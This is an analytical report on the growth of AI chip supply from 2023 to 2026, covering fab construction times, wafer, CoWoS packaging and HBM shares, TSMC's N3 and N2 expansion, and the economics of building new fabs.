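Some of this time is hard to avoid in any country. Engineers can't test a clean room before builders have finished it, or learn from a wafer before it has gone through the fab. In VerWey's sample, plants took an average of 19 months to start production in Japan and 20 in South Korea, which gives a rough idea of how quickly companies can work in favourable conditions. Advanced fabs are more complex than most of the plants in his sample, so they may take longer.

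Permits can add a year or more to the time it takes to build a fab in the United States. A 2017 report by the president's science advisers found that air-pollution permits could take 12 to 18 months for some large projects, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. The Environmental Protection Agency later set a target of six months. Permits can also delay changes to existing fabs. In Oregon, Intel obtained a flexible permit that approved 150 to 200 equipment and process changes in advance, which saved it hundreds of working days.

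VerWey warned that federal subsidies might make this worse by triggering reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act, which averaged 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018. That average covers 1,276 reviews of all kinds of projects, so it is weak evidence about fabs. The law can't explain the delays at TSMC's first Arizona plant, because construction began before Congress approved the subsidies.

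Labour is a better explanation for Arizona. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* notes that the United States had seen no large-scale fab construction for more than 20 years and that few builders had the necessary experience. VerWey counts 22 new US fabs in the 2010s, but many of those were smaller. US builders also don't work around the clock, which is one reason Exyte gives for the slower pace. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* recommends testing a digital model of the plant before construction begins, so that builders find mistakes earlier.

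Companies and governments can reduce problems with permits and inexperience, as TSMC's progress in Arizona suggests. Singapore, for example, prepares industrial sites with power, roads and even ready-made buildings before a chipmaker arrives. When Micron first considered building a fab in Taiwan, Taiwan's government helped it acquire land and sped up the paperwork.

The longest delays often come from the owner's decisions. Intel began installing tools in Fab 62 in Arizona in October 2026, some time after finishing the building's shell. Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona* reports that Intel expects the plant to start operating before the end of 2028 but hasn't said which process it will use. Since the shell was already finished, the delay in installing tools suggests that Intel was waiting for customers or a new process.

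An empty shell can be a sensible precaution. It costs far less than a complete fab, and if demand arrives, the owner has already finished one of the slowest stages. But the owner risks spending billions of dollars on a building it never fills.

Demand affects TSMC's schedules too. In January 2026 Wei said that the timing of a second Kumamoto fab would depend on customers and market conditions. By April TSMC had decided to equip it for 3 nm chips and start volume production in 2028. The company also brought its second Arizona fab forward because American customers urged it to. A surge in demand can therefore shorten delays caused by owners' caution, but it shortens construction much less. It can also lengthen the wait for tools if every chipmaker orders at once.

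### Comparing the estimates

Published estimates of the time it takes to build a fab range from 18 months to five years, mostly because they differ in what they count.

Wei gave the fullest estimate in April 2026. "It takes two to three years to build a new fab," he said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and another one to two years to ramp up production. He was answering an analyst's question about Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant, so he had a reason to stress how hard it would be to compete with TSMC. But his estimate fits TSMC's record in Arizona, where construction took about three years and production was still ramping up a year and a half later.

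The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three to five years to "build" a fab, without specifying what this includes. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gave the same range and concluded that the industry is slow to respond to demand. Wei's two periods also add up to three to five years, so the estimates agree if the safety reports include the ramp. If the reports mean construction alone, their estimates are too high for most of the plants that VerWey studied.

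| Source | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor Industry Association | 18 to 24 months | Building a fab, with no exact start or end |
| VerWey | 19 to 26 months, depending on the region | Start of construction to first production |
| Tom's Hardware, citing Exyte | 19 months in Taiwan, 38 in the US | Permits, design and construction |
| TSMC | Two to three years, plus one to two | Building a fab, then ramping it up |
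| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Three to five years | Not specified |

VerWey's average of 22 months leads to a similar total once the missing stages are added. US permits add 12 to 18 months, so production starts after about three years, and a ramp of one to two years brings the total to between four and five and a half years. In Taiwan, where permits take less time, three to four years is more realistic.

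*GATE* (2025), an economic model of how AI might automate work, uses VerWey's study to set the time the supply of AI computing takes to adjust at two years, with a range of one to four. Two years is about right for the first wafers from a new plant, but too short for its full output. However, the model makes faster expansion more expensive, which is reasonable because spending more can speed up the supply chain only so far.

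A simple calculation shows how much a new plant can contribute in the medium term. Suppose a company starts construction on the day demand rises. If the plant takes B years to build and its output then rises steadily to full capacity over R years, in the first five years it produces the equivalent of

5 − B − R/2

years of full output, as long as the ramp ends within the five years. With Wei's shortest times (B = 2 and R = 1), that is two and a half years of full output. With his longest times (B = 3 and R = 2), it is only one year. Spending a year on permits before construction would reduce these figures to one and a half years and about three months.

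Waiting to see whether demand will last delays a new plant further, and after the glut of 2022 and 2023, chipmakers had good reason to wait. In the meantime, AI companies had to compete for the chips that existing plants could make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* forecasts that the largest AI companies will keep growing in the near term by acquiring a large fraction of the world's AI chips.

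## 2023 to 2025: AI demand takes a larger share of existing capacity

When ChatGPT started the AI boom in late 2022, the supply of AI chips could grow a great deal without new fabs because they used so few of the world's advanced wafers. In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that Nvidia used about 0.5 per cent of leading-edge wafers. If other customers had given up enough wafers to raise that share to 50 per cent, the supply of Nvidia's chips could in theory have grown a hundredfold.

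By 2025 AI's share was much larger. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12 per cent of the world's advanced logic wafers that year. They also used over 90 per cent of the supply of both CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which left almost none for AI companies to take from other buyers.

The two wafer figures are shares of different totals, so they don't mean that AI's share rose 24-fold. The 2023 estimate also covers only one company, while Epoch AI's covers four. Epoch AI counts only wafers made at 3 to 5 nm, and the 2023 estimate probably covers a wider range. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia sold about 770,000 AI chips in 2022, nearly all of them A100s, which are 7 nm chips. At 40 working dies per wafer, as in the earlier example, those chips used about 19,000 wafers, which is 0.5 per cent of 3.8 million. The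 world made only about 2.5 million wafers at 3 to 5 nm even in 2024, so a pool of 3.8 million probably includes 7 nm wafers. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of 3 to 5 nm wafers at 5.4 per cent in 2024 and 7.4 per cent in 2025.

### How Epoch AI estimates AI's share

Chip designers don't publish how many wafers they use, so Epoch AI works it out from their sales. Its *Methodology* for its chip component data explains the calculation, and Nvidia's H100 and H200 in early 2024 are a good example.

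Epoch AI first estimates the number of chips sold by dividing revenue by the average price. About $13.8 billion of sales in the first quarter of 2024, at $25,000 each, gives 551,000 chips, and the second quarter's $16.2 billion gives 649,000. Nvidia doesn't report revenue for each model, so Epoch AI estimates the mix. Its *Methodology* for chip sales attributes about 80 per cent of the relevant revenue in 2023 and 2024 to the H100 and H200.

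Next, Epoch AI allows for the lag between a finished wafer and the sale of the accelerator, with 10 weeks as its central estimate. A quarter has 13 weeks, so ten thirteenths of the chips sold in one quarter came from wafers finished in the quarter before. The number of H100s and H200s that used wafers from the first quarter of 2024 is therefore

10/13 × 649,000 + 3/13 × 551,000 ≈ 626,000

The assumed lag for packaging and memory is eight weeks. Epoch AI also adds chips that Nvidia and AMD have made or started but not sold, which it estimates from the value of the two companies' inventories.

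Epoch AI then estimates the parts needed to make the chips. With 40 working dies per wafer and a packaging yield of 97 per cent, the 626,000 chips needed about 16,100 wafers. To estimate memory spending, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the gigabytes per chip and the price per gigabyte.

The last step is to estimate the total supply. TSMC reported revenue of $6.07 billion from 5 nm wafers in the first quarter of 2024, which at $17,500 each is 347,000 wafers. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC makes 90 per cent of the world's supply, so the total is 386,000. Adding 80,000 wafers at 3 nm gives 466,000, of which the H100 and H200 used about 3.5 per cent. Including the H20, a slower version that Nvidia made for China, raises the share to 4.6 per cent. This is close to Epoch AI's figure of 5.4 per cent for all of Nvidia's AI chips in 2024, when sales rose from quarter to quarter.

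TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates for the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between. It measures HBM in dollars because Micron has published estimates of the whole market, about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

### How reliable the estimates are

The number of chips sold is one of the largest sources of uncertainty. Most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence intervals for sales span a factor of about two. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia, which has disclosed some of its shipments, and least confident in those for Amazon.

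The wafer count also depends on the price per wafer, which Epoch AI estimates at $17,000 to $22,000 for 3 nm. At a higher price, the same revenue would come from fewer wafers. Epoch AI's central estimates give 1.28 million 3 nm wafers from TSMC in 2025, about 8 per cent more than SemiAnalysis counted.

Epoch AI doesn't track chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Huawei and some smaller companies, and it has no inventory data for Google and Amazon. Both omissions make AI's share look smaller than it was.

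Some outside evidence supports the method. In 2025 Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 chips after the US government restricted their export to China. Dividing that by the estimated cost of the parts in each chip gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range others had reported independently. Epoch AI also estimates that AMD used about 55,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, close to JP Morgan's estimate of 52,000. Their estimates for Google differ more, with 81,000 from Epoch AI and 96,000 from JP Morgan, perhaps because JP Morgan counts other chips that Broadcom supplies.

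Epoch AI has published two estimates of AI's share of advanced wafers in 2025, 12 per cent and about 10 per cent, which amount to nearly the same number of wafers. The 12 per cent figure assumes a lag of 16 weeks, so it compares the chips of 2025 with wafers made from about September 2024 to August 2025. Fabs made 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers in that period, so AI's share was roughly 400,000. The later *Methodology* gives the 10 per cent figure, along with 7.1 per cent for 2024. The 10 per cent figure is based on calendar year 2025, when fabs made 3.83 million wafers, so AI's share was about 380,000.

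The estimated rise from 7.1 to 10 per cent is better supported than the share of about 11 per cent that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives for both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI itself estimates that the four designers spent $3.1 billion on logic in 2024. At $17,500 a wafer, that would buy 177,000 wafers, or 7.1 per cent of the year's supply. An 11 per cent share would have cost nearly $5 billion.

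### How AI companies got more wafers

AI companies could pay much more for wafers than most other customers. A 5 nm wafer at $17,500 provides about 39 finished H100s, so each H100 contains about $450 worth of logic silicon. Nvidia sold the chip for about $25,000, so doubling the wafer price would have added less than 2 per cent of the selling price to its costs. A maker of cheap phone chips can't absorb an increase like that. For this reason Epoch AI calls logic a "softer constraint" than packaging or memory in 2024 and 2025. AI companies could outbid other buyers for logic wafers, but they had to wait for new packaging and memory capacity.

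The 5 nm data for 2024 show this reallocation. Nvidia's H100, H200 and H20 chips use a process in the 5 nm family. Between the first and third quarters, sales of these chips rose by 55 per cent, from 690,000 to 1.07 million, while world output of 5 nm wafers rose by only 4 per cent, from 386,000 to 403,000.

Some of these wafers probably became available because makers of phone chips and others moved from 5 nm to the newer 3 nm node. Output at 3 nm grew from 80,000 wafers in the first quarter of 2024 to 334,000 in the fourth, just as Nvidia needed more 5 nm capacity. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone uses more 3 nm wafers than all four AI chip designers combined. The next generation of AI chips, such as Nvidia's Rubin, also uses 3 nm, so their designers have to compete directly with Apple for wafers.

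TSMC also sold more advanced wafers overall. World output at 3 to 5 nm rose 53 per cent, from 2.5 million wafers in 2024 to 3.83 million in 2025. Few of the extra wafers can have come from plants that companies decided to build because of the AI boom, since by Wei's estimate a fab started in January 2023 would have opened in 2025 at the earliest. Most of the growth must have come from plants that TSMC already had or was already building. Some may also have come from filling lines that stood partly idle after the slump of 2023, because Epoch AI counts wafers sold rather than capacity.

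### Why packaging grew faster

CoWoS capacity grew almost fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025. The table gives the range of analysts' estimates that Epoch AI uses for each date and the growth between the midpoints of those ranges. The figure for 2026 is a projection.

| End of year | CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | 2.6 times |
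| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2026 | 90,000 to 110,000 | 1.4 times |

CoWoS wafers are the same 300 mm size as logic wafers, but TSMC uses them to make interposers. An interposer is a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring between finished logic dies and HBM stacks, which sit on it side by side. The wires are much denser than in ordinary packaging but far coarser than the transistors in the logic dies, so TSMC can make interposers with older machines and doesn't need EUV lithography. A packaging line is therefore cheaper and quicker to set up than a leading-edge fab.

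TSMC added packaging capacity for about 23,000 wafers a month during 2024 and about 32,000 more during 2025, whereas a fab started at the beginning of the boom would at best have been making its first wafers by the end of 2024.

Customers' spending also gives a rough idea of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers paid $4 billion for CoWoS in 2024 and $8.3 billion in 2025. This money had to cover TSMC's materials, labour and profit as well as its new equipment, yet the total is less than half the $25 billion to $35 billion cost of a single 2 nm fab. The total isn't a firm upper limit, because TSMC could have invested more than it earned at first.

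Larger accelerators didn't save much packaging capacity. Suppose an accelerator has one logic die of 800 mm² and six memory stacks, each 11 mm square. It needs at least

800 + 6 × 121 = 1,526 mm²

of interposer, so a wafer with 68,000 mm² of usable area can hold at most 44 of them. An accelerator with two dies and eight stacks needs 2,568 mm², and at most 26 fit. The wafer then carries 52 logic dies instead of 44, an improvement of only 18 per cent. To package many more dies, TSMC had to build more lines.

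Packaging was the tightest limit in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98 per cent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, but only 83 to 86 per cent for the rest of 2025. TSMC's chief executive, however, described CoWoS as "sold out through 2025 and into 2026". The remaining 14 to 17 per cent may have gone to designers that Epoch AI doesn't track. CoWoS-L, the version for Blackwell chips, also stayed scarce in mid-2025, while stocks of an older version built up.

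As packaging became easier to get, memory became the main limit. The table shows how much the supply of each part grew between 2024 and 2025, and how much of it the four designers took. The CoWoS totals come from dividing Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's wafers by its estimates of Nvidia's share.

| Part | Growth in world supply | Share used in 2024 | Share used in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 1.5 times | 7.1% | 10% |
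| CoWoS wafers | 1.8 times | Over 80% | 87% |
| HBM, by value | 1.9 times | 66% | 90% |

AI companies also got more memory partly by taking a larger share of the market. Their spending on HBM rose 2.6-fold, as the market grew 1.9-fold and their share of it grew 1.4-fold. These figures are in dollars, so they reflect changes in price as well as quantity. Chinese companies had been major buyers until the United States restricted exports of HBM to China in December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung alone shipped about 7 million stacks to China that month, just before the rules took effect.

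### Splitting the growth into wafers, share and performance

We can use the accounting identity to divide the growth in AI computing between these causes. The numbers are clearest for Nvidia in the first year of the boom. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's total sales for the first nine months of 2023 and of 2024.

| Nvidia, January to September | 2023 | 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
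| Chips sold | 825,000 | 2.63 million | 3.2 times |
| Computing sold (H100-equivalents) | 646,000 | 2.09 million | 3.2 times |
| Computing per chip | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.01 times |

Nearly all the growth came from making more chips. The average speed of the chips sold barely rose, because the H20 took the place of the older A100. The A100, which had less than a third of the H100's speed, had almost disappeared from sales by 2024. Nvidia had slowed the H20 so much to comply with US export rules that it counts as only 0.15 of an H100. The H20 made up 24 per cent of the chips Nvidia sold in those nine months of 2024 but less than 5 per cent of their computing power.

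The A100 and H100 have dies of about the same size, so three times as many chips required roughly three times as many wafers. Epoch AI has no estimate of total wafer output for 2023, but output is very unlikely to have tripled in a year. Much of Nvidia's growth in that period must therefore have come from taking a larger share of the wafers.

For 2024 to 2025, Epoch AI's data cover all the major designers. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s. Dividing Epoch AI's figure of 2.7 for the growth in yearly additions by the growth in wafers and in share leaves the growth in performance per wafer:

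2.7 ÷ (1.53 × 1.41) ≈ 1.25

| Factor | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Part of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | 2.50 million | 3.83 million | 1.53 times | 43% |
| Share used for AI | 7.1% | 10% | 1.41 times | 34% |
| Computing per AI wafer | | | 1.25 times | 22% |
| All three | | | 2.7 times | 100% |

The last column uses logarithms, because the factors multiply. For wafers, for example, it is ln 1.53 ÷ ln 2.7. (The percentages don't quite add up to 100 because of rounding.)

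The number of wafers used for AI more than doubled in 2025, from about 177,000 to 380,000. Growth in total wafer output contributed somewhat more to this increase than AI's larger share of that output. The 2025 figure is almost four times the 100,000 wafers that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave as an example of a requirement for human-level AI that would be easy to meet.

The split depends heavily on the estimates of AI's share. If AI had used 11 per cent of wafers in both years, reallocation would have contributed nothing, and computing per wafer would have grown 1.76-fold. The timing is also imprecise, because some chips sold in early 2025 used wafers from 2024. But the increase in wafers for AI would still account for at least 43 per cent of the growth, whatever the source of those wafers.

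A 1.25-fold gain in computing per wafer is small for a year in which Nvidia introduced a new generation of chips. Its Blackwell chips have a little over twice the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, but each contains two large dies made with a process from the same 5 nm family, so they are only slightly faster per unit of silicon. Some of the gain came from export policy. If all the H20s that Nvidia sold in early 2024 had been full H100s, its average computing per chip would have been 26 per cent higher. After the US government restricted H20 exports in April 2025, Nvidia could use more of its wafers for faster chips.

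Counting chips instead of wafers makes design look more important. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers the largest AI systems from 2019 to 2025 and finds that their speed doubled every nine months. The number of chips in the leading systems and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year, so each contributed half of the growth. The difference is partly because this study covers a longer period, including the change from the A100 to the much faster H100, and because it counts a two-die Blackwell package as a single chip.

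## 2026: foundries expand as advanced wafers run short

In 2025 AI companies could get more logic wafers by outbidding other customers, who used about nine tenths of the supply at 3 to 5 nm. This became much harder in 2026, because Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all came to rely on TSMC's N3 process.

TSMC began selling N3 wafers in 2023, mostly for phones and PCs. AI chip designers then joined Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel in the queue for them, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

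| Designer | AI chips on N3 | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Google | TPUv7 | In production during 2025, with far larger volumes in 2026 |
| AMD | MI350X and parts of the MI400 | MI350X already on N3 by early 2026 |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | First wafers in early 2026, most output in the second half |
| Nvidia | Rubin | Production rising during 2026 |

Rubin accounts for most of the new demand, although Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more of its older Blackwell chips in 2026. Rubin systems also need N3 wafers for their main processor, Vera, and for network switches. In the July *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said AI agents were also increasing demand for ordinary processors. TSMC was working with its customers to divide the wafers between processors and accelerators.

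### AI's share of N3

Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60 per cent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. Their figures cover accelerators, the processors that run alongside them, and network chips.

In 2025 most N3 wafers still went into consumer electronics. According to Epoch AI's figures, the four largest accelerator designers used about 380,000 wafers at 3 to 5 nm that year. Nvidia, whose chips were still in the 5 nm family, used about 280,000 of them. The other three, Google, AMD and Amazon, therefore used at most about 100,000 N3 wafers, or about 8 per cent of the 1.28 million that TSMC made.

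| Year | AI's share of N3 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | At most about 8% | Calculated from Epoch AI's estimates, accelerators only |
| 2026 | Just under 60% | Chiam and colleagues, all AI-related chips |
| 2027 | 86% | Chiam and colleagues, all AI-related chips |

Part of the jump between 2025 and 2026 comes from the wider definition, and the later figures are forecasts made in March 2026. TSMC doesn't publish AI's share of N3, but its accounts are consistent with a rapid shift. According to UDN, N3 rose from 25 per cent of wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 33 per cent in the third.

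If the forecasts are right, AI companies have nearly used up what they can gain by taking N3 wafers from other buyers. Raising their share of N3 wafers from 60 to 86 per cent multiplies their supply by 1.43, but taking the remaining 14 per cent would multiply it by only 1.16. To grow further, they would then need new N3 capacity or a different node.

Phone makers are the most likely to give up wafers in the meantime, because expensive memory is raising phone prices and hurting sales. Chiam and colleagues expected phones to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. A quarter of those wafers would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUv7s. That is only six or seven Rubins per wafer, perhaps because each Rubin also needs a share of the processors and network chips made on N3.

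The extra dies would also need packaging. In March Chiam and colleagues thought that packaging was becoming easier to get, and that TSMC was planning its CoWoS lines around the number of N3 wafers it could make. But in July Wei called packaging capacity "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". Both accounts can be true if TSMC keeps packaging capacity roughly in line with wafer output, with little to spare. Wei also said that power-management chips, which TSMC makes on nodes of 90 nm and older, had run short because AI data centres needed so many.

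### Getting more from existing fabs

TSMC's quickest response was to get more wafers out of its existing fabs. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 utilisation to exceed 100 per cent in the second half of 2026, which is possible because a fab's stated capacity is a rating that good scheduling can exceed. TSMC also moved some N3 process steps to other fabs that had room for them.

Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026) reports that TSMC also uses software to schedule wafers, choose settings for each machine and decide when a machine needs cleaning. Software that compares the settings of new machines with those of existing machines cut the time needed to approve the new ones for production by more than 20 per cent.

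TSMC shipped 4.476 million wafers of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, about 10 per cent more than in the second, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). Some of that increase came from new N2 fabs, so higher productivity added less than 10 per cent.

TSMC also converted N5 lines to N3. Tom's Hardware reports that N3 reuses 85 to 90 per cent of N5's tools. Much of the conversion is taking place at Fab 18 in Tainan, which has four phases (sections that the company can build and equip separately) for each node.

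Conversion moves capacity from one node to another without adding much to the total. It can take wafers from AI companies, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a process in the 5 nm family. TSMC's revenue suggests this hadn't yet happened on a large scale. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, N5 fell from 36 to 28 per cent of wafer revenue, but total revenue grew from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion. N5 revenue therefore stayed about the same, while N3 revenue rose by about 70 per cent. Higher prices may account for part of the rise.

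### Five N2 phases in one year

TSMC began volume production of N2, the node after N3, in the last quarter of 2025. It planned to start production in five phases within the first year, two in Hsinchu and three in Kaohsiung. Tom's Hardware calls this unprecedented, noting that TSMC ramped N3 in two or three phases in 2023.

TSMC expected first-year N2 capacity to be 45 per cent higher than for the first version of N3. Press reports put N3 capacity at around 60,000 wafers a month by the end of 2023. Tom's Hardware infers from these figures that N2 capacity will be about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. TSMC hasn't confirmed the number.

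Starting several phases together limits the damage if an earthquake, a power cut or a contaminated machine disrupts one of them. It may also speed up the ramp, because engineers in each phase gather their own data on defects and TSMC can copy a fix found in one phase to all the others. TSMC reported that yields on N2 were improving faster than they had on N3, even though N2 uses a new, more complicated type of transistor.

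In October UDN reported Wei's forecast that yearly N2 capacity would more than double in 2027. Most of that increase doesn't require more fabs. If capacity rose steadily from almost nothing to 90,000 wafers a month during 2026, it would average 45,000 a month for the year. Staying at 90,000 throughout 2027 would then double the yearly total.

Chiam and colleagues expect many phone chips to move to N2. That could also free N3 wafers for accelerators, much as the move to N3 probably freed 5 nm wafers in 2024.

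### New N3 fabs

The slowest response was to build more N3 fabs. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target, as Wei explained in the company's October call, but it made an exception for N3.

| Fab | Progress by October 2026 | Volume production due |
|---|---|---|
| New fab in Tainan | On schedule | First half of 2027 |
| Second fab in Arizona | Installing tools | Third quarter of 2027 |
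| Another new fab in Tainan | Just announced | First half of 2028 |
| Second fab in Kumamoto | Plans on schedule | 2028 |

The first of these four plants should open more than four years after ChatGPT started the boom, and it will take longer still to reach full output. Demand did lead to new plants, as Bostrom expected, but none of these four will supply chips before 2027.

TSMC also sped up construction. Tom's Hardware reports that it built or converted nine fab phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four. In October Wei said the company had nearly 20 fabs under construction, and it planned to build 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad over several years. These totals include packaging plants, and the nine phases include conversions, so neither figure shows how much new wafer capacity TSMC is adding.

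In July TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion. Wei said the new money would pay for "four or more" fabs, including packaging plants, but gave no schedule. According to UDN, TSMC's third Arizona fab could begin to contribute in 2028 at the earliest.

### Spending and the equipment forecast

TSMC began 2026 with a capital budget of $52 billion to $56 billion. In April it said spending would be near the top of that range, and in July it raised the range to $60 billion to $64 billion. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported that the company kept that range in October. At that level, TSMC will spend about 60 per cent as much in 2026 as in the previous three years together. Between 70 and 80 per cent of the money is for advanced processes, and 10 to 20 per cent is for packaging, testing and making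 masks.

TSMC's forecast of the equipment it needed rose much faster than its budget. By the end of March 2026, the number of tools it expected to need was 1.5 times its late-2025 estimate, and by July it was 1.9 times. Cliff Hou, the company's deputy co-chief operating officer, gave these figures in a September 2026 talk, reported in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months*.

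The midpoint of TSMC's budget range rose by only 15 per cent over the year, from $54 billion to $62 billion. Timing probably explains much of the difference, because TSMC has to order many tools long before it pays for them in full. Its board approved about $146.6 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC’s 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026). That is more than twice what TSMC planned to spend during the year, which suggests that it will spend much of the money in later years.

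TSMC spent $40.64 billion in the first nine months of the year, including $13.84 billion in the third quarter, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. It had to spend over $19 billion in the fourth quarter to reach even the bottom of its range for the year.

Capacity doesn't increase in proportion to spending. Wei said in July that the budget had grown partly because tool prices had risen. Analysts expected it to rise again in 2027, with forecasts averaging $75 billion and reaching $85 billion at Goldman Sachs and $90 billion at UBS, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*.

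### The decision to build a fab

An example shows why a chipmaker might hesitate to build a plant even when it has more orders than it can fill. Suppose a plant costs $30 billion and makes 500,000 wafers a year when full. Each wafer sells for $12,000 more than the cost of its materials, labour and power, so the full plant earns $6 billion a year after those costs. The table compares three outcomes over ten years of operation, ignoring interest and the time the plant takes to reach full production.

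| Demand after the plant opens | Income over ten years | Result after paying for the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Full for ten years | $60 billion | $30 billion gain |
| Full for three years, half full for seven | $39 billion | $9 billion gain |
| Full for three years, then idle | $18 billion | $12 billion loss |

Interest makes every outcome worse, because the owner pays for the plant years before selling the first wafer. If interest is 10 per cent a year and the first year's income arrives three years after the payment, even ten full years of income only just cover the cost.

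TSMC's plants as a group do much better than the one in this example. In the third quarter of 2026 the company kept 66.4 per cent of its revenue after production costs, although it had paid off many of its older machines. But TSMC is building many plants at once, and a slump would hit them all together. If ten plants like the one in the example stood idle after three years, the loss would be $120 billion. TSMC had $126 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September.

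Nvidia and TSMC also stand to lose very different amounts if the forecast is wrong. Nvidia sold the H100s from one 5 nm wafer for about $975,000. If TSMC makes one wafer too few, it loses a $17,500 sale and some packaging work, while Nvidia loses more than 50 times as much in sales. But if TSMC builds one plant too many, it is left with the empty building and the tools, so it has good reason to build less than Nvidia would like.

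### Did TSMC expand too late?

Chiam and colleagues write that TSMC was "caught flat-footed" by AI demand. The boom began in late 2022, but the company's capital spending didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025. By 2026 TSMC had no spare clean rooms, so it couldn't add capacity just by buying more tools. Chiam and colleagues expected the company to fall short of demand for another two years.

Wei says customers' forecasts are a poor guide to how much to build. Each customer believes its own forecast, he said in July, but "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, if three AI companies each expect to win half the market, their orders add up to one and a half times the real demand. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate, and Wei said it does so carefully because of the large sums involved.

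TSMC also checks whether its chips will be used or stored. In July Wei said the company was looking at the progress of AI data centres, down to their locations and racks. By October it had sent its own staff to check construction and power supplies at data centres in the United States, and Wei said the results were good.

He was confident about demand until 2029 or 2030, but said, "Whether in between there's a dip or not, I'm not very sure." A dip could be expensive for a company opening so many plants at once. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) quoted Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading firm eToro, as saying that if AI companies slowed their spending, "chipmakers would feel it quickly". Wong said borrowing costs or slower work on new AI models could cause such a slowdown.

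TSMC's caution was easiest to defend in 2023. The industry was in a slump after the pandemic, AI chip production was limited more by packaging than by wafers, and AI used only a small share of the advanced wafer supply. Ordering an N3 plant that year would have meant betting that AI companies would need large quantities of N3 wafers three years later.

The defence is weaker for 2024 and 2025. Wei says that TSMC has "a very good idea" of its customers' product plans for several years ahead, so the company must have known well before 2026 that the main AI designers were all moving to N3. It couldn't know how many chips they would sell, but the equipment forecast it made in late 2025, three years into the boom, was far too low, and TSMC had nearly doubled it by July.

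Wei estimates that a fab takes two to three years to build. On that schedule, even a plant started in early 2024 would have made its first wafers in 2026 or early 2027, so it would have eased the shortage in 2027 much more than in 2026.

Nobody outside TSMC knows how large the shortage is. In July an analyst at Deutsche Bank suggested that demand for chips at 3 nm and below was 30 to 50 per cent above supply, and asked whether the real figure was much larger. Wei wouldn't give a number but said "the gap is very big".

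### Sharing the risk

Customers can take on part of the risk of building new plants by paying for wafers in advance, signing long contracts or accepting higher prices.

With a prepayment, the customer pays before the plant opens and receives wafers later. In the example above, a non-refundable deposit of $12 billion would cover the owner's loss if demand ended after three years. But if the owner credited the deposit towards wafers delivered in those three years, while the plant was still full, none of it would be left to cover the loss when orders stopped.

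A long contract can protect the plant's owner in the same way without a deposit. If customers agreed to pay for all the plant's wafers for five years, whether they needed them or not, the owner would recover the full $30 billion. This works only if the customers can pay, and AI companies that spend heavily in expectation of future income might be unable to do so in the slump the contract was meant to cover. Chiam and colleagues say that large AI developers' commitments to buy computing already let TSMC's customers see demand several years ahead, but those commitments are to pay the companies that supply the computing, not TSMC.

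Adding $8,000 to the price of each wafer would raise the example plant's income from $6 billion to $10 billion a year, enough to pay for the plant in three years. Makers of AI chips could easily absorb the increase, which would add about $205 to the cost of an H100.

In July Wei ruled out very large price increases, saying that customers couldn't survive if TSMC raised prices four- or fivefold and that he wanted enough profit to pay for continued expansion. This restraint keeps customers loyal, but it lets the companies with the most to gain from extra wafers pay only a small part of what those wafers are worth to them. But higher prices wouldn't guarantee more fabs, because a foundry with little competition can also profit from a shortage by charging more without expanding.

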